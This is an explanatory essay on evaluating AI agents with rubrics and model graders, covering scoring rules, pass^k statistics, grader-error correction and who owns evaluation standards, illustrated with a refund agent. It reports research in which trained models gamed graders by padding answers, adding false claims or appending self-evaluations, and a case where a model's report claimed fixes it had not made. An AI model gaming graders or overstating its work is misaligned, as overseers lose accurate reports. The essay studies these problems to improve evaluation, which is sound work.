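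To measure the first cause, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training and from 63% to 75% during science training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

The grading mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the refund example, the grader might give credit for an explanation that includes the amount but not the reason, infer a reason the agent never stated, or accept a general remark about refund policies in place of the actual cap. Both graders made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first kind, which was the most common.

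A better grader didn't solve the second problem. The panel of judges compared answers from the original model with answers from the model after medical training with the stronger grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

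The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalised undesirable content or required the grader to check whether a claim was true. A model could therefore gain points by writing more, and the trained model's answers became longer and contained more false claims. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are less skewed towards inclusion, but 76.1% of their weight still rewards it. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with a more balanced rubric, so they haven't proved that the imbalance caused the decline. The judges that worked without a rubric were also models, and people might have preferred the longer answers.

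*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on questions not used in training. The score from the grader used in training kept rising, but on medical questions a stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. Strictness alone wouldn't explain these declines, because a stricter grader's scores would be lower throughout but would still rise along with the training grader's.

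The paper's remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick reliably earns points. With this change, the stronger grader gave the largest model tested scores up to 2 points higher in medicine and up to 7 points higher in science late in training. The scores still fell from their peak, but by less than they did when every criterion was used.

Duplicate criteria count the same thing more than once, and they also make it less effective to leave criteria out at random. If three criteria all reward an apology and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Keeping or leaving them out as a group raises that to 50%. Qi and colleagues found redundant criteria in about a quarter of rubrics.

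Other methods repair the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects before training begins, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes and tries to preserve the original requirements. Mahmoud and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by He and colleagues in which models learned to fool graders by adding long evaluations of their own work. The researchers responded by adding criteria against this.

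A team that never trains its own model can still run into the same problem. If its engineers rewrite the agent's instructions every week and keep whichever version scores best, they also select for tricks that earn high scores from the grader, though more slowly than training does.

### Should the criteria be secret?

Keeping the criteria secret stops developers from writing instructions that target the exact wording, and models from memorising the answers from public websites. Patel and colleagues used business cases with restrictive publisher licences. They accept that this makes the benchmark less open, but argue that it makes high scores harder to dismiss as memorisation.

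Lee and colleagues instead told the agents every condition they would grade. No agent could fail because of a hidden requirement, so the scores reflected ability to do the research rather than luck in guessing what the scientists wanted. The test still wasn't easy. The instructions included rules of conduct, such as requiring the numbers in a paper to match the agent's experiment records, and 114 of the 135 papers broke at least one of them.

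This suggests that publishing a criterion is fairly safe when the only practical way to meet it is to do the work. An agent that knows it must verify the customer before paying can do so, which is what the shop wants. But an empathy criterion that an agent can meet with a pasted apology is weak even if it stays secret.

Outsiders also can't challenge hidden criteria, as *GAPS* did with HealthBench's.

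Hiding a rubric's text doesn't prevent a model from gaming it during training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the model saw the questions but not the rubrics, and learned what the grader rewarded from the scores alone. Anyone who can submit work repeatedly and see the score can do the same, so limiting the number of scored attempts may protect a benchmark better than hiding the rubric.

The shop has no good reason to hide its policy from its own agent. It could publish the requirements but keep the test conversations and the transcripts with planted flaws private. A manager should also read a sample of trials each month without the rubric and say which version of the agent she would rather use. If the scores keep rising but she prefers last month's agent, the engineers should stop tuning and find out which behavior is raising the scores.

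## Should partly right work earn partial credit?

Even with sound criteria and consistent graders, the shop still has to turn a list of verdicts into a score. Suppose its rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the refund agent meets all of them except the $100 cap. The trial scores either 90% or zero, depending on which of two common rules the shop uses.

### Averages, all-or-nothing passes and gates

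Let s_i be 1 if the trial meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and let w_i be that criterion's weight. A weighted average gives credit for each part:

average = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i.

An all-or-nothing rule passes the trial only if it meets every criterion, which is the same as multiplying the verdicts:

pass = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_n.

Yao and colleagues use a small version of this in τ-bench, where they calculate the score by multiplying the result of the database check by the result of the check for required facts.

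A gate is a criterion whose failure fails the whole task, whatever the other scores. If g is 1 when the trial meets every gate and 0 otherwise, then

gated score = g × average.

| Trial | Average | All-or-nothing | Average with the cap as a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the cap, meets the other nine criteria | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for the order number twice, meets the other nine | 90% | 0 | 90% |
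| Never replies | 30% | 0 | 30% |

The silent agent gets 30% because it never exceeds the cap, repeats a question or makes a false promise. To prevent this, the shop should make the refund a gate too.

A high pass mark is a poor substitute for a gate. If a trial needs a weighted average of 80% to pass, one that breaks the cap but is otherwise perfect will still pass unless the cap makes up more than 20% of the total weight.

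Splitting a requirement into several criteria can also change its weight by accident. If the shop divides "explains the refund" into five equal criteria and leaves the identity check as one, the explanation counts five times as much as the check. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets, avoids this by having finance experts fix the weight of each category, however many criteria it contains. The resulting weights range from 0.08% for the file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation.

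### What partial credit shows

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. Its example is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. An engineer should prefer this agent to one that fails immediately, because there is less to fix, though the customer might not value the partial progress.

An all-or-nothing score can hide a lot of progress. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same trials from three benchmarks under different rules.

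| Benchmark | Trials that passed every check | Average share of checks passed | Trials that passed at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

HarveyAI-Lab has about 60 checks per task, and the agents tested on it passed all of them in roughly one trial in 600. If only a full pass earns credit, a new agent could be much better than the old ones and still score close to zero.

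Much of the gap between partial-credit and all-or-nothing scores is arithmetic. An agent that meets each of ten criteria 93% of the time has an average score of 93% with partial credit. If the criteria are independent, it meets all ten only 0.93^10, or 48%, of the time, and with 60 criteria the figure is 1.3%. On BusinessCaseBench, requiring an answer to meet every criterion lowered a score from 88.4% with partial credit to 49.6%. Failures tend to cluster, as errors in long jobs do, so real all-or-nothing scores are often higher than independence would predict. They still depend heavily on how finely the author divided the task, so they are bad for comparing agents across benchmarks.

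Changing the scoring method usually affects agents' scores more than their ranking. In Krsteski and colleagues' data, the correlation between agents' all-or-nothing and average scores was at least 0.975 on every benchmark, though two of the three benchmarks had only five and seven agents. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking, tripled the weight of one category at a time, and no model moved by more than one place.

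Dropping criteria altogether can affect rankings more than reweighting them. *RubricAtlas* (2026) grades research agents on two tiers of criteria. Claude came first under all five weightings that combined the tiers, but GLM came first when only one of the tiers counted.

The ranking can also reverse if agents fail in different ways. Suppose agent A always exceeds the cap but meets the other nine criteria, so it averages 90%. Agent B meets all ten in 60% of trials and only five in the rest, so it averages 80%. Under an all-or-nothing rule, B scores 60% and A scores zero. The shop should prefer B, at least if B doesn't pay strangers in its bad trials.

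A team can locate faults from the verdicts on individual criteria, without awarding partial credit. It can publish a strict score and keep the verdicts for its engineers. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of financial research, reports the share of all criteria met, the weighted score, and the share of questions on which the agent met every criterion.

### Good scores for unusable work

If a score is an average, an agent can make up for breaking the cap by being polite. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) uses an all-or-nothing rule to measure whether the work is usable. On each of its 100 everyday tasks, an agent passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety. Of 84,600 trials, 40,871 were fully correct, but 4,560 of those, or 11%, failed a safety criterion. The tasks that use a rubric have about eight criteria each, so a trial with one safety failure could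 still have averaged nearly 88%.

That 11% isn't a rate of actual harm. One safety criterion forbids passing on a screenshot that shows a bank upload token, while another requires a plan to cover a child's school pickup, so an agent can fail it by leaving the pickup out. Koc and colleagues don't rate how serious each failure was.

The rule can be too strict for some purposes. In one task, the user asks for a restaurant that suits everyone's budget, schedule and diet, and for the exact files behind the decision. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 trials but passed only 220. Another 518 trials failed solely because the agent didn't name the required files. The user asked for the files, so failing these trials isn't unfair. But if naming them had been optional, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%, and the higher rate matters more to someone who only wants a restaurant.

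As in SWE Atlas, one wrong verdict can fail a whole trial. In a sample of ShellBench verdicts, the model grader had failed 16 (8%) of the 202 criteria that people judged the agents had met. At that rate, a perfect trial with eight criteria would pass only about half the time if the errors were independent. The researchers sampled the grader's passes and fails separately, so its usual error rate may be lower. At 2%, the same trial would pass 85% of the time.

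### Choosing the gates

Gates are a good compromise if the team can say which failures make the work useless. Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, do this for 60 software tasks written by senior engineers. They label most criteria with one of four severities:

- *crux*: the point of the task;
- *critical*: missing it sinks the work;
- *major*: missing it may sink the work;
- *minor*: worth getting right, but rarely decisive.

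A trial passes only if it fully meets every criterion rated crux or critical. These make up 374 of the 1,287 criteria, and failing the others doesn't block a pass. The grader doesn't see the severity ratings, so they can't influence its verdicts, and the team can change the pass rule later without regrading.

More than half of these gates concern something other than whether the code works. In one task, the agent had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it failed because it opened its report by saying that it had fixed the labeling when known problems remained. Sonnet fixed one real bug, added checks to expose the remaining problems and said what it couldn't fix. An average score might well have favoured Opus. The gate makes sense here because someone who believes the report may train a fraud detector on bad labels.

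For the refund agent, the gates should probably be whether it checks the customer's identity, stays within the cap and gets the money to the customer. It can lose a few points for repeating questions. A criterion shouldn't be a gate if the manager can't say what goes wrong when an agent misses it. If she makes every criterion a gate, she is back to all-or-nothing scoring.

### Succeeding once or every time

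A similar choice arises when an agent passes some trials of a task and fails others. If it succeeds on each trial with probability p, independently, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, whereas pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each trial has a 75% chance of success and k is 3, pass@k is 98% and pass^k is 42%. Pass@k suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. It makes little sense for refunds, since a second attempt doesn't recover the money lost in the first.

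A team doesn't know p, so it has to estimate these figures from n trials with c successes. Yao and colleagues give the estimators

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The first formula is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. If the refund agent passes 8 of 10 trials, there are 120 groups of three and 56 of them contain no failure, so pass^3 is 47%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cautions that the formulas assume earlier trials don't affect later ones, so the shop must reset its test database each time.

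The shortcut of calculating 0.8^3, which gives 51%, is too high on average because it can count the same successful trial more than once in a group, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks with 20 trials each, uses this shortcut. The unbiased estimate is crude for a single task, because it is zero whenever there are fewer than k successes, even if the agent sometimes succeeds. Over many tasks, though, its errors balance out, while the shortcut's bias doesn't. A simpler option is to keep k well below the number of trials.

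Pass^k must be calculated for each task and then averaged. Suppose an agent always succeeds on one task and succeeds half the time on another. Its pass^3 is 1 on the first and 0.125 on the second, which averages 0.56. Cubing its average success rate of 0.75 gives only 0.42. Anthropic's guide uses the same 75% and 42% as an illustration, but that calculation is correct only if every task has the same success rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when success rates vary, average pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k.

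In ShellBench, the difference is large.

| Three trials of each task | All models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate on one trial | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| All three passed | 26.5% | 48.8% |
| All three, if calculated from the average | 7.9% | 24.4% |
| At least one passed | 59.9% | 75.1% |
| At least one, if calculated from the average | 81.4% | 94.7% |

The averages make the agents look less consistent than they were and make retrying look more useful than it was. In two thirds of the groups, the three trials either all passed or all failed.

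Pass^k shouldn't replace the ordinary pass rate. Each customer with a broken lamp normally contacts the shop once, so the pass rate is the share of customers the agent would serve properly. Pass^k helps show whether the failures are spread over all kinds of request or concentrated in a few kinds, which the shop could send to a person.

### How precise the score is

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that researchers too often report a pass rate from a single run. Even with several runs, a score needs a confidence interval, usually a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For a pass rate p from N independent results, it is roughly

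p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

It is hard to decide what N should be. In sudo L7, each model attempts 60 tasks three times. If all tasks were equally hard for the model and its attempts were independent, N would be 180, and a pass rate of 50% would have an interval of ±7.3 points. If the three attempts at a task always had the same result, the repeats would add no information, so N would be 60 and the interval would be ±12.7 points. The actual interval is somewhere between the two. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 52.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46.1%, and Heiner and colleagues rightly treat that gap as noise. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Fable 5.1 is large enough to be real even if N is 60.

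Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N trials each,

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / N) / M.

More trials shrink only the second term. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 trials each, the standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 trials as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which is far too low. With success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they were here, even unlimited trials per task would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the shop wants to know how its agent will handle next month's complaints, it should add new tasks before it runs more trials of the old ones.

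Confirming a high threshold takes many tasks. If the shop wants to be 95% confident that its agent obeys the cap at least 99% of the time, fifty perfect trials are far too few. The agent would need 299 independent successes without a failure, because an agent with a true rate of 99% has a 5% chance of doing that by luck.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A confidence interval doesn't correct for a grader that is wrong in a consistent direction. It distorts the score in the same way as a faulty outcome check, where a is the share of bad work that passes and b is the share of good work that fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work backwards from the score to the true success rate p:

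p = (score − a) / (1 − a − b).

The team has people grade a sample to estimate a, the share of failed attempts that the grader passes, and b, the share of successful attempts that it fails. In one of the paper's examples, a is 30% and b is 10%. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time then scores 48%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 84%. Scores are too high for agents that succeed less than 75% of the time and too low for those that succeed more often. An agent that never succeeds would score 30%.

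The correction adds uncertainty because a and b are also estimates. For that 30% score, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-graded examples to get an interval narrower than ten points. By the same formula, it would take roughly 640 examples to get an interval that narrow for an agent with a true success rate of 50%.

Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction is unreliable when the grader is weak, because 1 − a − b is then small and dividing by it magnifies every error. The grader's error rates can also differ between the models under comparison. When one model graded answers to biology questions, 1 − a − b was 0.18 for one set of answers and 0.53 for the other. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on one model's answers can make the worse model appear better with high confidence. The shop should therefore have people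 grade a sample from each agent it compares.

Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, was more stable. In its simplest form, it takes the human pass rate on the sample and adds the model grader's pass rate on all trials minus its pass rate on the sample. Suppose people pass 70% of the sample, while the model grader passes 80% of the sample and 76% of all trials. The estimate is 70 + (76 − 80), or 66%. This works well if the sample is random. If the manager has deliberately added bad trials to the sample to test the grader, Lee and colleagues' formula is better because it accounts for errors on good and bad work separately.

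Both methods need human verdicts on whatever the score counts. In ShellBench, people checked single criteria but not whole trials, so those checks aren't enough to correct its pass rates.

### Cost and time

In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of trials at an estimated $1.10 each, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at $0.19. Most buyers would want to know that, but that doesn't mean cost belongs in the score. An agent that never replies would earn marks for low cost, just as it would for efficiency. Scores would also change whenever a supplier changed its prices, even if the agents' work stayed the same.

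A more useful figure is the cost per success, the cost of all trials divided by the number that succeed. On ShellBench, it is about $1.76 for Astra and $0.31 for Sol, based on list prices for the models' tokens and excluding grading and infrastructure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* says that the total should also include failed attempts, recovery and review. If a manager spends $5 worth of time checking each refund, the costs rise to $9.76 and $8.45, so Astra goes from costing more than five times as much as Sol to costing about 15% more. None of these figures include the money an agent loses by paying the wrong person.

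Anthropic's refund example tracks tokens and response times separately from the grading, so each reader can decide how much a faster or cheaper agent is worth. A time limit belongs in the score only if late work has failed. If the shop's payment system closes a session after 15 minutes, an agent that takes 16 hasn't refunded the customer, and the grader can fail any run that exceeds the limit. If customers only dislike waiting, the shop should report the typical and slowest times next to the pass rate.

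## Who should set the standard and answer for it?

Better measurement can't settle several of the decisions in the refund rubric. Someone had to decide that breaking the $100 cap fails a trial while repeating a question loses only a few points, that a matching email without an order number doesn't pass the identity check, and that 99% compliance is good enough. If the agent later refunds too much, the shop will want to know who made those decisions.

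The work involves four duties:

- *writing* the standard, which includes the tasks, the criteria, the anchors and the pass mark;
- *approving* it, which means confirming that it matches the shop's policy and covers what the shop cares about;
- *applying* it, by running the trials and giving the verdicts;
- *deciding on release*, using the verdicts and anything else that matters.

A model can draft criteria and give most of the verdicts, but the person who chose to rely on the model has to answer for them.

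### One expert with the final say

The simplest arrangement puts one person in charge of the standard. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), from machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain's website, recommends this for most small and medium-sized companies. It calls this person a "benevolent dictator" and suggests the customer service director for an AI support agent. The person in charge can take advice but makes the final decision.

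Putting one expert in charge of the standard saves a lot of time. If two managers disagree about whether a curt reply is acceptable, the engineers may wait weeks for an answer while the agent keeps sending curt replies. With one expert in charge, they can ask her and continue their work.

The expert doesn't necessarily have to start alone. hamel.dev's *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025) suggests that both groups read the early failures together, because engineers notice tool errors and product managers notice confusing replies. The expert takes over later and judges whether the customer got what they needed. She should have the transcript and the resulting email or database record on one screen so that she can check what the agent said about the payment.

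Appointing one expert settles disagreements over grades but doesn't show that her grades are right. The essay readers of 1961 each had consistent tastes but disagreed with one another, and any one of them, grading alone, could have produced a consistent set of grades. The shop can test for such personal taste by having a second manager independently grade 30 of the same transcripts. It can reasonably follow the first manager's taste on warmth and brevity, but the definition of an identity check should come from the policy.

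### A central team with many contributors

A larger company may have dozens of agents and no one who understands them all. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found it most effective to have dedicated teams own the core evaluation software while product teams and domain experts write most of the tasks and run the evaluations. It also encourages salespeople and customer success managers to contribute tasks, with a coding agent handling the programming.

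The argument for this division is that each group does what it knows. The support manager has met the customer who comes back a week later and asks for another $70, so she can write a test for that case. She probably doesn't know how to keep files left over from one trial from helping the next, but a central team can fix that once for everybody.

However, a product team that writes and runs its own tasks still decides how its own work is tested. Even with shared software, the team can leave out the hard cases, and no one else gains the authority to stop a release. The recommendation also rests on one company's experience, without a published comparison of the alternatives.

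### The people the agent serves

Both arrangements leave the standard with insiders, who can misjudge what customers will think. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a practitioner whose team tested a chatbot on a varied group of users. A young Black woman found it patronizing, a reaction the team hadn't anticipated. Another practitioner described the opposite mistake, in which technical staff saw a bug but the user was delighted with the result.

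Kraus and Kroll, researchers at Cisco Systems, argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, teams should train and evaluate it on data that represent those users' preferences. Their examples are detecting toxic language and picking out the main points of a text. Judging whether an explanation of the refund cap is clear seems similar, and customers are better placed to do it than the shop's engineers.

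The shop shouldn't let customers set the refund cap, though, because most of them would prefer a $140 refund to a $100 one. But it can ask them whether the explanation made sense, and whether someone who has lost the order email could get through the identity check.

Getting several groups to agree is harder than consulting them. One interview participant held a meeting to define what her company was evaluating and found that the designers and product managers meant the user's experience, while the AI engineers meant something quite different. They settled on "groundedness", which is whether the customer's own documents support an answer. She said it was the measure they were "rejecting the least". This kind of compromise is practical, but it may leave out what each group cares about most.

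A majority vote can hide customers' objections just as it can hide graders' objections, a problem that Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* also describes. If 51 of 100 customers find the refund message clear and 49 find it confusing, the majority result is "clear."

### An outside evaluator

An outsider has the least reason to want the agent to pass and can apply the same test to competing products, which helps a shop choose between suppliers. Outsiders found many of τ-bench's faults, including the high score it gave a silent agent. Insiders can be candid too, as OpenAI was about SWE-bench Verified.

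An outside evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to please the client, so hiring one doesn't guarantee independence. The more common problem is probably that outsiders don't know enough about the business. Reading the shop's refund policy won't teach them the many things its staff consider too obvious to write down.

### Turning unstated requirements into criteria

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, worked on exactly this problem. They built 94 tasks with seven companies, covering work such as hiring, procurement and clinical trials. The researchers fixed the format of a task, and the companies supplied the content. Each company took about a month, with meetings at least once a week:

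1. The company demonstrates how it does the work.
2. Both sides choose a part of the work that they can test separately and that still matters professionally.
3. The company's experts supply or check the reference answers, often using decisions the company has already made.
4. The team runs current agents on the tasks and revises the grading until it reflects what the company would accept. This took three or four rounds per company.

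The demonstration can show that the task involves more than the original request described. One company that handles clinical data first asked for an agent to convert Word documents into JSON, a structured data format. When the company showed the researchers its work, they learned that the agent also had to identify the phases of a trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to the right form fields and check the constraints. A rubric based on the original request would have tested only the file conversion, not these additional steps.

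The same approach could help the refund shop. Its policy may say only that refunds can't exceed $100. If an evaluator watches the manager handle twenty complaints, they may notice that she always checks for an earlier refund on the same order. She might never have thought to mention this check, but it prevents two $70 refunds on one order. It should become a criterion, along with a test in which the customer has already received some money.

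Using past decisions as the answer key is riskier. In one of the hiring tasks, an agent reads 24 résumés and chooses six candidates to interview. The requirements range from an internship of more than three months to "passion for cutting-edge technology". Code then compares the agent's choices with the company's. If the real shortlist also had six names, choosing at random would score 25% on average. No agent averaged more than 39% across the 11 hiring tasks.

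Lu and colleagues treat this mainly as a failure of the agents' subjective judgement, but some of it may come from the recruiters. Another recruiter at the same company might have chosen a different six, and without a second recruiter's score it is hard to know how well an agent could have done. The method records the company's decisions, including any bias in them, and the rejected applicants have no chance to object.

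Whoever applies the standard can also unintentionally change it slightly. Two experts, one strict and one lenient, checked 1,000 of the model grader's verdicts. The lenient expert agreed with the model 89.7% of the time and the strict expert 85.0%. The gap is small, but a company that wanted the strict expert's standard would get one closer to the lenient expert's. The grader was Claude Opus 4.6, which also powered the highest-scoring agent, so the company might reasonably want a second model's verdicts as well.

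### How organisations divide the work

Most organisations seem to have much less structure in place than any of these proposals describes. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They concentrated on 86 survey responses about agents already in production or in a pilot.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected results). They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the agent in use, and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Of the five teams with a benchmark, one wrote its benchmark from scratch with experts, and four adapted material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

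Benchmarks were sometimes expensive or impractical to build. Teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data. A supplier of voice agents had to adapt its product so much for each client that no standard test would fit. The real test of an agent that prepares insurance approvals came much later, when a patient's approval was delayed or somebody lost money.

People did much of the checking. In the survey, 74% of respondents said that people check the agent's work, 52% used a model grader and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question, and they could choose several methods. They weren't asked which method they relied on most, so the paper's summary goes too far in claiming that 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation. Still, the interviews support the general picture, since every team that used a model grader also had people review its work. Some teams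 sent an expert the uncertain cases and a random sample of the confident ones.

Human review often meant approving individual actions. In one company, an agent recommended fixes for technical faults and engineers carried them out. With this kind of review, a person makes the release decision for every action instead of once for each version of the agent. If the shop's manager approved every refund, she could stop a $140 payment even if the rubric had missed the problem, but she would spend much of her day approving correct refunds.

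The people who build the agent often test it too. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies connected with one start-up accelerator. In 19 of them, developers did the testing alongside their other work. Five had dedicated testers, and three waited to hear from users after release. Seven of the 27 had no explicit criteria. Start-ups are short of staff, so the situation is probably better in large companies.

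Larger companies have trouble as well. In June 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 157 respondents at organisations with at least 100 employees. According to its report, *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026), half of the organisations had released an agent or another language-model feature that passed internal evaluations and then failed in front of customers, and a quarter had done so more than once.

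That figure doesn't show how often a passing evaluation is wrong, because it depends on how many products each company has released. If 5% of products that pass evaluation later fail a customer, a company that releases 14 has about an even chance of at least one failure. Still, evaluation before release isn't enough. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of the organisations checked quality on live traffic in real time. The model provider supplied the main evaluation tool for 17% of them, and another 17% had no dedicated tool.

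Many companies are nevertheless prepared to rely on evaluation results alone. In the June survey, 66% allowed some releases without human review or were working towards it. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that a similar figure fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Plumb presents the fall as growing caution, but part of it could easily come from differences in who answered, as could part of the nine-point rise before it. VentureBeat describes its June respondents as self-selected, and even a random sample of 157 would have a margin of error of about seven points.

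### Results that nobody acts on

An evaluation may go unused. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, and 17 had trouble turning results into improvements.

Part of the trouble was technical, because a product may combine a model, a prompt, a search system and many settings, and a low score doesn't show which of them to change. One participant said a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to improve if nobody knows what caused it. Another admitted it was sometimes easier to start again.

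The rest was about authority. The participant whose company had settled on groundedness asked what the company would do about a score of 0.5. The best answer she got was that it would "monitor for trends". When she asked whether it would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered. Another participant described colleagues who got bad results late in a project and released the product anyway, promising to deal with the problems later.

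For the technical part, the researchers recommend changing one thing at a time and recording its effect. They also suggest writing down each component's most likely failure, how the team would detect it and what the team could adjust. One participant's team began with a list of things that must never happen, turned them into requirements and linked every test to a requirement. A failed test then shows which requirement the product broke, although someone still has to find out why.

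Better diagnosis wouldn't have helped the woman who got no answer about withdrawing the product. Her company needed to decide what it would do before it saw the score. The refund shop could write its rules in a few lines:

- If the agent pays an unverified customer in any trial, the release waits until the manager has read the transcript and the engineers have fixed the cause.
- If the agent obeys the cap in fewer than 99% of trials, the engineers fix it and test it on new tasks.
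- If only the clarity score falls, the manager can release the agent, but she has to record her reason.

The manager can still change these rules if they work badly, but she'd have to do it openly, which is harder than ignoring a disappointing number.

### When one team holds all four duties

Suppose the engineers who built the refund agent also write its rubric, approve it, run the trials and decide on the release. They know the agent better than anyone and can work quickly, but they have also promised to launch it on Monday.

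Engineers who want to launch their agent can inflate its score without cheating. Say the agent passes 86 of 100 trials and needs 90. The engineers read the 14 failures, find five that the grader should have passed, and correct them, which raises the score to 91. These corrections are fair, but the grader also passed five trials that it should have failed, so the agent's true pass rate is still 86%. Nobody caught those errors because the passed trials weren't delaying the launch, so nobody read them.

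Someone without a stake in Monday's launch would be more likely to check a sample of the passes as well. They might also ask why the team removed a difficult task last week, or why it switched to a model grader that gives higher scores.

Some interview participants described pressures of this kind. One used evaluations to argue for continued funding, and said that in an early project, user-centred evaluations matter only so far as they help the project advance. A team in that position has little reason to look for bad news, though its results aren't necessarily wrong. It's unclear how much separating duties would improve the results, since neither the interviews nor the surveys compared companies that separate them with companies that don't.

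A small shop can't appoint four people to judge one agent, and it doesn't need to. It could divide the duties between three people it already employs:

| Duty | Person responsible | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The support manager, with an engineer's help on the checks | She consults customers about clarity and the finance manager about money. |
| Approving it | The finance manager | He compares the criteria with the refund policy before anyone sees the scores. |
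| Applying it | The engineer, using code and a model grader | The support manager regrades a random sample that includes passes and failures. |
| Deciding on release | The support manager | She follows the rules agreed in advance, and the finance manager has to agree to any exception. |

Giving the support manager both duties is a compromise. She knows the work best and will have to deal with the angry customers if the agent fails, so she has good reasons to be careful. But she may also be desperate to clear a backlog of complaints, so she shouldn't be able to lower the pass mark by herself on the day of the release.

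If a team can enforce only one separation of duties, it should probably prevent anyone from changing the standard alone once the scores are in. An expert with the final say can still decide what counts as a clear explanation, but she has to do so before she knows which decision would let the agent pass.

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance leaves each organization to divide these duties itself. The US standards agency NIST has drafted AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. An organization that followed it would document its tests better, but would still have to decide who approves the standard and who can stop a release.

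The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on independence and responsibility. It is also voluntary, and it applies to companies that provide the underlying models. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, which EU law classes as having "systemic risk". Companies that sign that chapter agree to keep records of their evaluations and to assign clear responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring serious risks, and for checking that this work is adequate. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or an early search finds no suitable evaluator.

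The code separates managing a risk from checking how well someone manages it, which is a good practice for the shop to copy. But a model provider's compliance with the code offers the shop very little assurance about refunds. Independent evaluators may have tested whether the model helps with biological weapons, but they won't have tested whether it obeys a $100 cap in this shop's software.

### If the refund agent passes and then overpays

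Suppose the agent passes its evaluation and the shop releases it. In the first month, it handles 2,000 refunds and exceeds the cap in 60 of them by an average of $40, costing the shop $2,400.

The support manager released the agent, so she should act first. She can suspend it or require a person to approve each payment while the shop looks for the cause. The shop, not the agent or its supplier, has to deal with the customers, most of whom probably didn't know they received too much.

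The cause determines who has to answer for the failure inside the shop.

| What the shop finds | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The check looked at each payment separately, so two payments of $70 passed. | The support manager and the engineer, who wrote the check, and the finance manager, who approved it |
| The criterion was correct, but the model grader passed trials that broke it. | The engineer, who ran the grader, and the support manager if she skipped the sample |
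| No test included a customer who asked for a second refund. | The support manager, who wrote the tasks |
| The trials showed that the agent broke the cap 3% of the time. | The support manager, who released it anyway, and the finance manager if he agreed to the exception |
| The engineer changed the agent's instructions after the evaluation and didn't test it again. | The engineer, and the support manager if she had no rule requiring a new test |
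| The policy doesn't say whether the cap applies to each order or each customer. | Whoever owns the policy |

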